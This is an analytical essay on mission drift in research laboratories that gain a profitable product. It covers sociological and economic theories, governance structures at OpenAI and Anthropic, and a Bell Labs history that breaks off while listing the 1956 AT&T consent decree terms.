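# Mission Drift in Research Organizations After a Breakout Commercial Product

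## What mission drift means and how it can be recognized

Mission drift is a lasting shift in an organization's activities away from its declared purpose. Scholars have mostly used the term for charities and social businesses, but it also fits research laboratories, especially those that invent something very profitable. Such laboratories have behaved very differently from one another. In 1952 AT&T, then the American telephone monopoly, held a nine-day symposium to teach engineers from 40 companies how to make transistors, after each company had paid a $25,000 licence fee, according to the Computer History Museum's *1952*. OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit laboratory that would encourage its researchers to publish and share any patents with the world. It now sells access to its leading models and keeps their workings private.

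AT&T and OpenAI may each have acted for reasons that had little to do with the profits of a product. AT&T faced a government lawsuit, and OpenAI's founders wrote about the dangers of AI from the start. Their actions may therefore not show that AT&T stayed faithful to its mission while OpenAI drifted.

### The terms

An openness norm is an expectation that an organization shares its results, data, code or patents with outsiders. A safety norm is an expectation that it slows, limits or checks its work to prevent harm, even when this sets back its other goals. A breakout product is one whose revenue becomes large enough to change what the organization depends on. That threshold varies with the organization, since sales of $10 million a year would transform a laboratory of fifty people but barely affect AT&T. A safeguard is a rule, ownership form, contract, licence or law meant to keep a norm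 in force when breaking it would be profitable.

Management scholars tend to define drift by how it looks from outside. Grimes, Williams and Zhao, in *Anchors Aweigh*, treat it as a gap that audiences perceive between an organization's actions and its image, meaning what outsiders take to be central and distinctive about it. That definition works for an airline or a film studio, whose customers see most of what it does, but outsiders see much less of a laboratory. A laboratory could hold back its best results for two years before anybody noticed, and it would still have drifted during that time. Audiences may also disagree about whether drift has occurred. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020) point out in their reply, *Anchors Aweigh?*, that one group may think a shift fits the mission while another objects to it as drift. An organization's conduct is therefore a better measure of drift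 than outsiders' perceptions, though those perceptions can provide clues.

Grimes and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that drift can be good for an organization. Conditions change, and an organization that never departs from its founding image may fail. Calling a change drift describes its direction, and whether the new direction is worse has to be argued separately.

### Revision, new means and decline

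An organization that announces a new purpose before acting on it has revised its mission, and outsiders can argue about the new purpose in the open. If its conduct changes before the wording does, it has already drifted by the time it announces the new purpose. Facebook's leaders long described its mission as making the world more open and connected, then adopted a new statement about building community. Grimes and colleagues present the new statement as a response to public criticism of what Facebook had been doing, so on their account the wording changed after the conduct did.

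Varendh-Mansson and colleagues note that earlier scholars kept the word "drift" for slow, unintended change that people often notice only in retrospect, and they worry that a broader use makes drift hard to distinguish from ordinary strategy. They have a point, but a laboratory that closes its research on purpose has moved as far from its mission as one that did so gradually and unintentionally. Intent is also hard to establish from outside, and the order of events is easier to check.

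An organization may also change its means while keeping its purpose. Microfinance lenders make small loans to poor people. When many of them took for-profit status, Muhammad Yunus, the Nobel Peace laureate, accused several of mission drift. Defenders answered that the lenders needed public capital to reach enough of the poor, and Varendh-Mansson and colleagues report that the criticism then receded. A for-profit lender that still serves the poor has changed its means but not its purpose. Grimes and colleagues cite research on lenders that moved toward wealthier clients by making larger loans. A rising average loan may therefore be a sign that a lender's purpose has changed, though it can also mean that existing borrowers have prospered. A laboratory that sells a product to pay for research it still publishes has, like the lender that still serves the poor, changed only its means.

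An organization can also drift because it lacks money. Inquirer Business' *Beware when your organization goes adrift from its core purpose* retells the story of the YMCA from a book by Greer and Horst. The YMCA began in 1844 as a Bible study group for young men in London. In the 1970s and 1980s, as its revenue fell, it emphasized fitness and played down Bible teaching. Greer and Horst count this as drift, and the YMCA did move away from its founding purpose, but the cause was falling revenue rather than a breakout product. This is a single second-hand example, but laboratories run short of money too, and a poor laboratory, like a rich one, may sell its patents or take on commercial work. Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, argues that OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 because it had to raise the money its models would cost. OpenAI released ChatGPT,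 its breakout product, three years later.

### Legal forms

An organization's legal form determines who makes decisions and who may keep the profits. A control right is the legal power to decide a matter, such as choosing the directors. Ebrahim, Battilana and Mair (2014), in *The governance of social enterprises*, identify two difficulties for organizations that pursue a social mission through markets: they must answer for two kinds of performance at once, and to several parties with different claims. The legal forms below divide those claims differently.

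A charity may earn a surplus but may not pay it out to the people who control it. This rule, called the nondistribution constraint, does not stop a charity from chasing revenue or keeping its research secret. Most American charities state their mission each year on a public tax form, Form 990, so the forms provide a dated record of the mission's wording. OpenAI's *Form 990* (2025) states its mission in one sentence, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Ebrahim noticed that the word "safely" no longer appeared.

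A charity can also own a company. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, set up a taxable corporation in 2005 that its nonprofit foundation owns outright. The corporation can trade like any other business, and its profits belong to the foundation, but the foundation may still come to rely on them.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors, under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Directors meet this duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the public that is supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if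 the company is listed on an exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. In a company worth $500 billion, 2% is $10 billion of stock, so far more stockholders could sue after a listing.

The company must also report to its stockholders on the public benefit every two years. Ebrahim describes this report as annual and public, but Delaware law requires neither unless the company's certificate or bylaws do. On the whole, the form permits directors to give up profit for the mission but hardly compels them to. OpenAI's operating company has this form, and so does Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, as the cover of its *Form S-1* (2026) shows.

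An industrial foundation is a self-governing entity that owns or controls a company. In Denmark, such foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest corporations, according to *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018). Typically, a founder nearing retirement gives the company's shares to the foundation and, under Danish law, cannot take them back. The board usually elects its own successors and receives fixed fees, so takeover bids and stock options cannot influence it. An outside body occasionally chooses the directors. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the entire board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882.

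What an industrial foundation protects depends on its charter. The Hempel Foundation's charter, which Hansmann and Thomsen consider typical, puts the company's continuation first and directs profits to science, culture and charity once that is secure. A foundation with such a charter could keep out outside shareholders for a century without ever objecting to the company's laboratory working in secret. Industrial foundations are rare in the United States, where a 1969 tax law bars private foundations from owning more than 20% of a company's voting shares. Jones's *Enterprise Foundations* compares the OpenAI Foundation with these European foundations but classes it as a public charity, which the 1969 limit does not cover.

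The holder of a special voting share may have little or no claim on profits and still choose the directors or block a sale. In *Golden Shares and Social Enterprise*, Thomas (2023) describes a version in which managers hold all the votes, investors hold all the economic rights, and an independent foundation holds critical vetoes. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) and Orson Aguilar explain that the OpenAI Foundation's special share, called Class N, gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board and sole authority over safety and security decisions. The foundation would keep those powers even if it sold its 26% stake. Bracy and Aguilar belong to a coalition critical of OpenAI, which makes the concession more credible. Ebrahim is therefore wrong, or at least imprecise, to treat a 26% stake as the loss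 of nearly three-quarters of the control.

Special shares can also keep particular people in control rather than protect a mission. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing creates five classes of common stock and offers the public only one (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets this structure as allowing the founders' class of shares, together with the employees' votes, to overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to guard its mission.

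### Five questions for every case

1. What was the norm, and where did the organization write it down? A habit among researchers weighs less than a public statement, and a public statement weighs less than a charter or licence that somebody can enforce. Wording matters as well. In 2015 OpenAI promised to share its patents, but as for papers and code it promised only strong encouragement.
2. What was the product, and when did the money arrive? The useful date is when the organization could no longer pay its people without the product, which may be years after the launch. Investors' money needs a date of its own, since investors have expectations too.
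3. What changed, and did it change after the money? It helps to count things: papers, released code, patents licensed, weeks of safety testing before a launch. Money cannot have caused a change that came before it, except where managers acted in expectation of it.
4. What else could explain it? This applies to kept norms as much as to broken ones. The American broadcaster PBS recounts that Mervin Kelly, the president of Bell Labs, wanted to show that Bell shared its inventions willingly while the government's antitrust suit was under way. Kelly also expected other laboratories to improve the transistor. A norm of openness, fear of a court and plain self-interest would all have led to the same licences.
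5. Did any safeguard face a costly test? A costly test is an occasion on which keeping the norm would lose the organization money, speed or power.

A safeguard's clean record is weak evidence of its strength if it has never faced a costly test. Suppose a strong safeguard holds in nine out of ten costly tests and a weak one in two out of ten, and an observer initially thinks a safeguard is equally likely to be strong or weak. If it holds once, the odds that it is strong rise from 1:1 to 4.5:1, a probability of about 82%. If ten years pass without a test, the odds stay at 1:1, because strong and weak safeguards would have the same record. These numbers are made up, but the same pattern appears whenever strong safeguards hold more often than weak ones.

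A fair objection is that a safeguard may work by deterrence, as when nobody proposes a sale because everybody knows the trustees would refuse. Deterrence usually leaves evidence, such as a withdrawn proposal or a contract that managers rewrote to get it past the trustees, and that evidence should count. Without it, an outsider cannot know whether the safeguard deterred anyone.

Some promises are easy to keep, so keeping them is not much of a test. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it agreed with California's attorney general that its foundation would add, within a year, a director who did not also sit on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, reports that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was appointed about six weeks before the deadline, and counts two such directors out of eleven. OpenAI kept that term, but doing so required little sacrifice. Ebrahim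 notes that the foundation also has a safety committee whose powers could extend to halting a release. That committee would face a harder test if it thought a finished product was unsafe while customers were waiting and a rival was about to launch.

### An invented case

The founders of a hypothetical nonprofit marine laboratory promise in its charter to publish every method it develops for detecting poisons in shellfish. In 2008 the laboratory starts to sell a test kit, and by 2011 sales of the kit cover most of the salaries. The laboratory publishes twelve methods a year up to 2011 and three a year afterwards. The example includes a written norm, a product with a known launch date, and a change in publishing that came after the laboratory began to depend on the product's revenue.

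But a government grant that required publication also ended in 2011. A neighbouring laboratory lost the same grant and had no kit, and its output fell from ten methods a year to eight. The grant therefore probably explains a fall of about a fifth, and the kit is the most likely cause of the rest of the three-quarter fall at the laboratory with the kit.

The charter also gives a university a veto over any exclusive licence. In 2013 a drug company offers $20 million for sole rights to the kit, and the university refuses. The veto has held even though it cost the laboratory $20 million, but it never covered the unpublished methods. The laboratory has drifted on publishing but not on licensing, so a single verdict on "the mission" would be wrong about one of them.

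### When openness and safety conflict

Once a method is published, careless people can use it as well as careful ones, and nobody can take it back. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous method to itself therefore breaks a norm of openness to keep a norm of safety. OpenAI's founders had both concerns from the beginning. They promised to share patents in the same statement in which they wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could damage society "if built or used incorrectly". Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that outsiders have no clear standard for judging drift when an organization combines several goals. In their example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more basic science may be drifting from its commercial goal or investing in it.

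A laboratory with a breakout product has two reasons to withhold its research, safety and protecting sales, and would want to give only the first in public. Its conduct can help show which reason applies. A laboratory that withholds research for safety has little reason to hold back results that are harmless but useful to competitors. It would also be willing to show the dangerous results to outside safety researchers in confidence, and to delay its own products over the same dangers it cites for not publishing.

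## Theories of why a successful product changes a research organization

Sociologists, economists and lawyers have proposed several theories of how money could pull an organization away from its declared purpose. The oldest concern political parties and government agencies, and few of the theories were developed with a breakout product in mind, so applying them to a laboratory involves some guesswork. They also differ on whether the trouble starts with the payroll, the funders, the recruits, the managers or the owners.

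### Survival becomes the goal

The sociologist Robert Michels studied Germany's Social Democrats in *Political Parties* (1911). The party wanted to transform society, so it built an organization and hired full-time officials. Their wages and standing depended on the party's survival, so they grew wary of anything that might get it banned or drain its funds. Michels concluded that the party went on preaching revolution while its leaders acted more and more cautiously.

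The sociologist Robert Merton described a different route in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy. An organization adopts a rule to serve some purpose and rewards staff who follow it reliably. After years of this, staff value the rule for its own sake and apply it even where it defeats the purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) traces a change in the Tennessee Valley Authority's goals to its outside allies. Congress had created the agency in 1933 to dam the river, generate power and improve a poor farming region. To win over suspicious local interests, the agency ran its farm programme through the region's agricultural colleges, which were close to the better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organization shares decisions with outsiders who might otherwise oppose it. The agency later sided with its allies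 against other federal farm agencies and retreated from its policy of keeping wide strips of reservoir shoreline publicly owned.

Suppose a laboratory with 200 staff launches a product and grows to 2,000 on the revenue. Withdrawing the product for six months on safety grounds would then threaten 1,800 jobs, so even managers who aren't greedy might look for reasons to keep selling it. If Michels was right, the pressure to keep selling should depend on the size of the payroll the product supports rather than on its profit.

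Merton's argument suggests that a safety norm might decay while staff still complete every form in a safety review, long after the reviews have stopped changing any launch. A count of completed reviews would then be poor evidence that the norm survives, and a list of launches that reviewers had delayed or altered would be much better.

Neither the Social Democrats nor the Tennessee Valley Authority had a breakout product, however. If every organization that grows and lasts tends to drift, then drift after a launch is weak evidence that the product caused it. A laboratory that grew to the same size on government grants would make a useful comparison.

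### Dependence on whoever pays

When product revenue funds an organization's growth, it also changes whom the organization has to please. Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik argued in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978) that outsiders gain power over an organization when they control a resource it cannot easily replace. These outsiders seldom have to give orders, because managers anticipate their wishes. *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises* likewise treats heavy dependence on one resource provider as a cause of drift.

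The concentration of a laboratory's revenue matters as much as the amount. A laboratory with a million subscribers paying $20 a month takes in $240 million a year, and no single subscriber can dictate its research, though a corporate partner supplying the same sum could. The risk of losing subscribers to a better rival would push the laboratory to improve its product, but most subscribers would not care whether it published its methods.

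Revenue can also make a laboratory more independent. Donors attach conditions and change their minds, and governments cut grants or demand secrecy. A laboratory that supports itself can turn both down. This is probably the best argument that a breakout product protects a mission, and it applies most strongly to a laboratory that used to depend on one donor.

Grimes and colleagues propose that an organization is more likely to change its core activities when it has very little money to spare, or a great deal, than when its income roughly matches its needs. Managers with too little bend to their funders, and managers with too much stop being disciplined about what they try. Their example of excess is America Online, whose soaring share price let its chief executive attempt a $165 billion purchase of Time Warner. They do not test the proposition. If it is correct, income from a product helps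 a poor laboratory keep to its mission until its costs are covered, and any surplus beyond that makes drift more likely.

A product's effect also depends heavily on how closely it is connected to the mission. Ebrahim and colleagues distinguish between two types of hybrid, or organization that combines charity and business. A differentiated hybrid keeps its charitable work separate from its business, as a museum does with its gift shop. In an integrated hybrid the same activity serves both, as when a lender's loans to poor people are its mission and its source of income. A marine laboratory that sells test kits to fund unrelated research is differentiated. An AI laboratory that sells the models it studies is integrated, and its drift is harder to see because every new model counts as both research and a product.

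Separating research from the commercial side is a common remedy, but it can make research easier to abandon. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that an organization keeps several goals only if it includes people who value each of them, and they cite work suggesting that organizations with separate missions are prone to drop the one that few people value. A separate research unit has its own budget, which makes cuts easy to notice, but the unit is also easier to close.

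### Recruits and promotions

The people who value the original research mission may become a minority. If a company of 100 researchers doubles in size every year for three years, the original researchers make up at most an eighth of its 800 employees. Most of the newcomers joined when the company already had a famous product, and many came to work on it.

Promotion can have a similar effect because managers can measure a sales increase within a quarter, while the value of a basic discovery may take ten years to appear. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), James March distinguished exploration, which means searching for new possibilities, from exploitation, which means refining what already works. Exploitation brings sooner and more certain returns, so an organization that learns from its results increasingly favors it. This works well for a while but leaves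 the organization with few alternatives when conditions change. A breakout product strengthens the tendency because it gives managers a steady supply of quick, clear results.

March also ran a simulation in which individuals learned from an organization's shared beliefs while those beliefs shifted toward the views of the individuals who were most often right. When individuals conformed quickly, everybody soon agreed and the organization stopped improving. Some turnover helped because newcomers, though they knew less on average, thought differently. Heavy hiring is therefore not harmful in itself, but it does harm when recruits all resemble one another or conform too fast to bring in anything new.

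A small change in staffing can be enough to cause mission drift. Grimes and colleagues describe research on American liberal arts colleges that adopted enrolment management, a set of techniques for recruiting students and setting their financial aid. The colleges wanted an administrative tool, but it also brought market values that clashed with their older commitment to teaching.

March's theory predicts a narrower research agenda, but it has no direct bearing on openness or safety norms. A laboratory could stop exploring and still publish all its work, or explore widely in secret.

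### When it pays to direct scientists

In *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) built a formal model of when managers should tell scientists what to do. An idea passes through a series of stages and becomes a product worth V only if every stage succeeds. At each stage a scientist can take a practical approach, which moves the idea forward with probability p, or an alternative approach, which does not. Scientists learn which approach they prefer only after seeing the idea, and they prefer the practical one with probability α.

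In a university, scientists choose their own approach and earn a base salary, R. In a company, the manager always imposes the practical approach. A scientist who prefers a different approach suffers a loss equivalent to z dollars. The probability that a scientist has this preference is 1 − α, so the company must pay R + (1 − α)z.

Let Π stand for the value of reaching the next stage.

- Free scientists produce an expected gain of αpΠ − R.
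- Directed scientists produce pΠ − R − (1 − α)z.
- The difference in favour of directing them is (1 − α)(pΠ − z).

Directing scientists is therefore profitable exactly when **pΠ > z**, where Π equals V at the last stage. Companies offer extra pay of only (1 − α)z, rather than the full z, because some scientists would have chosen the practical approach anyway. Research on biologists' job offers has found that scientists accept lower pay for more freedom.

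Suppose p is 0.2 and z is $80,000. Directing scientists pays once Π exceeds $80,000 ÷ 0.2, or $400,000. If α is 0.5, the extra pay is $40,000. The table leaves out the base salary, which is the same whether or not scientists are directed.

| Value of the next stage (Π) | Gain if scientists choose | Gain if a manager directs them |
|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| $400,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
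| $2 million | $200,000 | $360,000 |
| $20 million | $2 million | $3.96 million |

A breakout product would raise the payoff, Π, from any research that contributes to it. When Π is $300,000, the laboratory does better by letting its scientists choose their own work, but when Π is $2 million, that freedom costs the laboratory $160,000 per stage.

A more valuable product also makes it worthwhile to direct earlier stages of research. With the same numbers, and with the base salary set to zero as in Aghion and colleagues' own example, a research line that leads to a $20 million product is worth directing in its last three stages, and one that leads to a $1 billion product is worth directing in its last five. Each earlier stage is worth roughly a fifth of the one after it, so multiplying the product's value by fifty adds only two stages. By this reasoning, a breakout product would lead an organization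 to direct the research closest to the product but not the most distant work.

Aghion and colleagues asked when an idea should move from a university to a company, and they did not study a laboratory that already had a large income. Extending their model to a breakout product assumes that the product raises Π while p and z stay the same. In practice, as they acknowledge, z varies among scientists. Those who value freedom most might leave once managers started giving orders. The remaining staff would then be cheaper to direct, which would give managers reason to direct them more.

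The basic model also treats direction as efficient whenever the condition holds, so a laboratory could drift from its declared purpose without making an economic mistake. But if the alternative approach can open up new lines of research, their value counts against direction. If that value averages $120,000 a stage, direction is worthwhile only when pΠ exceeds $200,000, which raises the threshold for Π to $1 million. A manager who ignores the new lines will start directing at $400,000, so between those two figures the product displaces research that was worth doing.

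Few laboratories control their scientists completely, and Aghion and colleagues also model companies such as 3M and Google, which have let some staff spend a day a week on their own ideas. In this version, a manager can give useful orders only after making an effort to understand the project. The chance that the manager makes that effort is (1 − α)pΠ/θ, where θ measures how costly it is. If θ is $1 million, the chance is 4% when Π is $400,000, 20% at $2 million and 80% at $8 million. As Π rises, scientists could therefore lose their freedom even if the official policy on free time stays the same. They cannot rely on a manager's promise not to interfere, because the manager chooses how much effort to make after they have accepted the job.

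### Amoral drift

Owners can change a company's purpose even when most of them support that purpose. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, compare a "clean" company that makes $100 with a "dirty" one that makes $150 and does $60 of damage to outsiders. Shareholders who feel responsible for the decision give the damage some weight between 0 and 1, and they will vote for the clean company if that weight exceeds the extra profit divided by the damage, here 50/60.

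Suppose that a company is worth $100 if it is clean and $150 if it is dirty, and that every shareholder would vote to keep it clean. A bidder who cares only about money offers $130 and announces that anybody who holds out will have to sell later for $110. Each shareholder owns too little to affect the result and so feels no responsibility for it. Selling is better either way, because $130 is more than $110 if the bid succeeds, and the shareholder can buy back in at $100 if it fails. They all sell, and the bidder turns the company dirty and makes $20. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. A well-meaning buyer won't reverse it, because that would mean paying $150 for a dirty company that would be worth $100 once it was clean.

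In this account, investors would have voted to protect the purpose, but nobody asked them to. Hart and Zingales add that American law has made takeover bids much harder, partly because common defences force a bidder to win a vote. They think some drift remains because many directors believe, wrongly in their view, that the law obliges them to maximize share value. Anthropic's planned listing would bring it closer to the kind of company they describe.

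If a clean company would lose its market to a dirty rival, staying clean might lead to more damage overall. Hart and Zingales raise this problem without solving it. It resembles the argument that a careful AI laboratory should stay at the frontier because less careful ones are already there. That argument could be correct, but it also justifies whatever makes the most money, so a laboratory that relies on it should be able to name a product it would refuse to release.

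*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the threat to a company's mission to staff and suppliers rather than shareholders. A young company cannot afford to pay scarce experts in cash, so it gives them shares. Salaried employees usually prefer a stable employer to a risky one, but employees with shares stand to gain enormously if the company grows. Skilled AI developers can also quickly find other jobs, so they have reason to favour riskier and more profitable choices. They can halt the company by leaving, which an ordinary shareholder cannot do. The chapter calls such staff and suppliers "superstakeholders".

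Its main example is the dismissal of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by the company's nonprofit board in November 2023. The board did not answer to shareholders. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and had offered them all jobs, and Altman was back within days. The crisis also put at risk a pending sale of employees' shares, which valued the company at $80 billion when it closed in February 2024, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

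The chapter describes its explanation of that week as speculative. Employees may have thought the board had acted badly or explained itself poorly, in which case they would have protested even if they had owned no shares. It would help to know whether those with the most valuable shares were the most likely to threaten to leave. The theory does explain why timing matters, though. OpenAI's staff received shares before ChatGPT existed, and the product's success made those shares worth defending.

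### Why a nonprofit's promise might hold

If shares are the problem, a ban on paying out profits should help. Henry Hansmann made the classic case for this ban, which he called the nondistribution constraint, in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). Donors and customers often cannot check what they are paying for, as when they fund famine relief abroad. A business owner could skimp and keep the savings. The constraint removes much of the reason to cheat, so people can trust the organization without being able to inspect it.

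Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) models why a nonprofit's managers have less reason to cheat than a business owner. They can't take a surplus as cash, but they can spend it on better offices, lighter workloads or larger staffs, which they value less. Suppose a dollar of these comforts is worth 50 cents to them, and each dollar saved by cheating does 70 cents' worth of harm to any manager's reputation and conscience. For each dollar saved, a business owner gains 30 cents by cheating, while a nonprofit's manager would lose 20 cents and so stays honest.

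Aghion and colleagues reach a similar result by a different argument. The head of a university does not share in its profits and so has little reason to spend effort directing its scientists, which makes a promise of academic freedom believable.

A breakout product weakens this protection because the constraint removes only a fraction of the temptation to cheat. If breaking the same promise saved $2, the comforts would be worth $1 to the nonprofit's manager, more than the 70 cents that cheating costs. The constraint also applies only to the nonprofit itself. Employees who own shares in a nonprofit's commercial subsidiary, as OpenAI's did, gain a full dollar from each dollar of its profit. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument would then apply to almost nobody except the nonprofit's directors.

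### What a safeguard would have to do

Wolf and Mair (2019), in *Governance in integrated hybrid organizations*, observe that scholars still know little about which mechanisms keep social enterprises true to their missions. The theories imply different safeguards, though, and researchers can test these against real cases.

If survival has become the goal, a safeguard must let the organization stop selling without collapsing. A reserve that could pay every salary during a six-month pause would do more than a sterner mission statement. If dependence is the cause, the safeguard must limit how much of any essential resource, including computing power as well as money, comes from one source. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter quotes Altman telling an interviewer, months before the dismissal, that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work. If recruitment is the cause, people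 who value the norm need a lasting say over hiring and promotion, and there must be enough of them to win an argument.

In the model of directed scientists, a manager's assurance that scientists may publish or choose their projects is least reliable when the product is doing best, because interfering is most profitable then. The model therefore implies that scientists need to hold these control rights themselves, through tenure or a contract that managers cannot revise. By the same reasoning, protecting a safety norm would require giving the power to delay a launch to someone whose pay does not depend on the launch.

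Hart and Zingales propose ways to protect a company's purpose from its future owners. A founder can keep special voting shares, leave a large block of stock to a foundation, write the purpose into the charter, or require a shareholder vote on important questions. They doubt that courts would enforce a vaguely worded mission, and they warn that a board nobody can remove may be incompetent. A vote protects the purpose only if most shareholders care enough about it.

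None of this would restrain superstakeholders, so the *Harvard Law Review* chapter looks at how companies pay people. Staff could receive more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if it did not, but a board that has drifted would be the wrong judge of whether it had met them. The shares would probably vest in about three years, while the worst harms might take decades to appear. Research cited in the chapter found that companies set environmental and social targets so that executives nearly always reach them. The chapter also considers bonds that a company need not repay as long as it keeps to its social goals. These would raise cash for salaries and make drift expensive, but too few investors may want to buy them.

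Several of these remedies rely on independent guardians, who can also fail. In a 2026 paper whose abstract is reprinted on LexBlog, Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed people decide how much profit to sacrifice. The only precedent they find is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and they conclude that its guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. One ice-cream company is weak evidence about research laboratories, but guardians whom investors cannot remove may still pursue the wrong policy for years. An outside body with nothing to gain from the product should therefore be able to replace guardians who neglect the mission.

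## Bell Labs: the transistor, Unix and the end of a monopoly

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, was AT&T's research arm for most of the twentieth century. Its scientists invented the transistor in 1947 and began the Unix operating system in 1969. AT&T taught other companies to make transistors, but a company it controlled later sued a university over Unix. By 2008, only a few physicists doing fundamental research remained at the laboratory.

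A case history can establish the order of events, turn up documents about motives, and sometimes show how a cause produced its effect, for example through a budget rule or a court order. It cannot show how often laboratories behave this way, or what AT&T would have done in other circumstances. In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, a study of AT&T's 1956 settlement with the government, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) point out that they can observe only the world in which the settlement took place.

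Famous laboratories are also a biased sample. Historians write about Bell Labs because its best decades were extraordinary, and a laboratory picked for its best decades will usually look worse afterwards, whoever manages it. Few people write books about laboratories that were secretive and mediocre throughout. According to Invention and Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great*, people can use Bell Labs to support almost any opinion about research. It helps a little to make comparisons within the case, such as between AT&T's conduct before and after the government sued it.

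### Telephone money and published science

In the 1950s AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones. Its local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary, which relied on Bell Labs for the technology. Regulators set telephone charges so that AT&T could recover its costs and earn a limited return. Research was one of those costs, so callers paid for it. A 1998 feature in MIT Technology Review called this a "research tax" on every phone call and sale.

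Regulation probably made it easier for AT&T to leave its scientists alone, because a company that can keep only a limited return gains less than an ordinary business from pushing them toward the most profitable projects. In this respect, AT&T's managers were a little like the university heads in Aghion and colleagues' model.

Even so, the scientists had no legal right to their freedom, which depended on management's favour. Clinton Davisson, who showed in 1927 that electrons can behave as waves, had to persuade his superiors to let him pursue the question. Karl Jansky discovered radio waves from space in 1932 while tracing static on transatlantic calls, but management barred him from pursuing what became radio astronomy. In 1938 Mervin Kelly, then the director of research, let a small group choose its own problems, but only within semiconductor physics. He told senior management in 1940 that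 such work would bring no immediate results for the business but might matter a great deal later.

Publishing helped the laboratory recruit. AT&T's *Bell System Technical Journal*, started in 1922, earned a strong reputation among physicists. William Shockley, who later led the transistor group, found Bell Labs attractive partly because he knew of Davisson's work. Publishing was also fairly safe, since AT&T could file for patents first, and rivals that learned to make better telephone equipment could not sell it to AT&T's local companies.

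### The transistor licences

John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, two members of Shockley's group, made the first working transistor in December 1947. Shockley devised a better design, the junction transistor, soon afterwards. The historian Jon Gertner told New Hampshire Public Radio (2012) that supervisors at Bell Labs were not supposed to compete with their staff, but that Shockley's ego led him to do so. Bell filed for patents in June 1948 and announced the invention on 1 July.

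Bell first taught outsiders about the transistor in meetings attended mostly by soldiers and military contractors. According to EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75*, a five-day meeting in September 1951 drew 300 people, all of them American citizens with military clearance. The second meeting, in April 1952, covered how to manufacture transistors and was open to companies that had taken a licence. Published counts of these companies range from 20 to 40. Bell's own history lists 26 American and 14 foreign licensees, while a typed attendance list from the time, which EEJournal later described, names 37 companies.

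*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) explains that the $25,000 each company paid was an advance on royalties. The royalty was 5% of a transistor's net selling price in 1950, and Bell cut it to 2% in 1953. The advance covered the royalties on the first $500,000 of sales at 5%, and on the first $1.25 million at 2%. The sum would have been minor for a large manufacturer but a real commitment for a young company, though sales could repay it. Sony, then struggling to stay in business, took a licence in 1953, and its 1957 pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units.

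AT&T waived transistor royalties for makers of hearing aids in honour of Alexander Graham Bell, who had worked with deaf people. According to PBS's *Hearing Aid*, the first hearing aid with a transistor went on sale in late 1952.

### The lawsuit and the 1956 decree

The government had sued AT&T and Western Electric on 14 January 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies, make AT&T buy equipment through competitive bidding, and make AT&T license its patents on reasonable terms. The complaint accused AT&T of threatening telephone companies with patent suits and refusing to let the telegraph industry use its basic vacuum-tube patents. In 1903 AT&T had announced that it would rely on superior science rather than patent litigation. If the accusations were true, it had not kept to that policy, but no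 court ever decided whether they were. The case ended without any testimony, as federal judge Biunno (1981) noted when interpreting the settlement in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc*.

The Defense Department took AT&T's side. Bell Labs had helped to develop radar in the Second World War, and the Bell System ran Sandia, a laboratory that developed nuclear weapons. In early 1952, with the department's support, AT&T got the lawsuit frozen on the grounds that the country needed the company for the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, AT&T lobbied the government to drop the case. The attorney general, Herbert Brownell, instead invited the company to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". In 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents for reasonable royalties, and the final settlement broadly followed that offer.

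The court approved the settlement on 24 January 1956. This kind of court-approved settlement, which binds a company's future conduct, is called a consent decree. Western Electric later reprinted the full text in a company book. Its main terms were:

- **Existing patents.** AT&T had to license them free to any applicant. General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patent rights with AT&T, got free licences only while they gave AT&T free licences in return.
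- **Later patents.** AT&T had to license these too, but could charge a reasonable royalty. If the two sides could not agree, a court would set the rate, and AT&T had to prove that its own figure was reasonable.
- **Licences in return.** AT&T could require applicants to license their own patents on communications equipment to it, also for a reasonable royalty.
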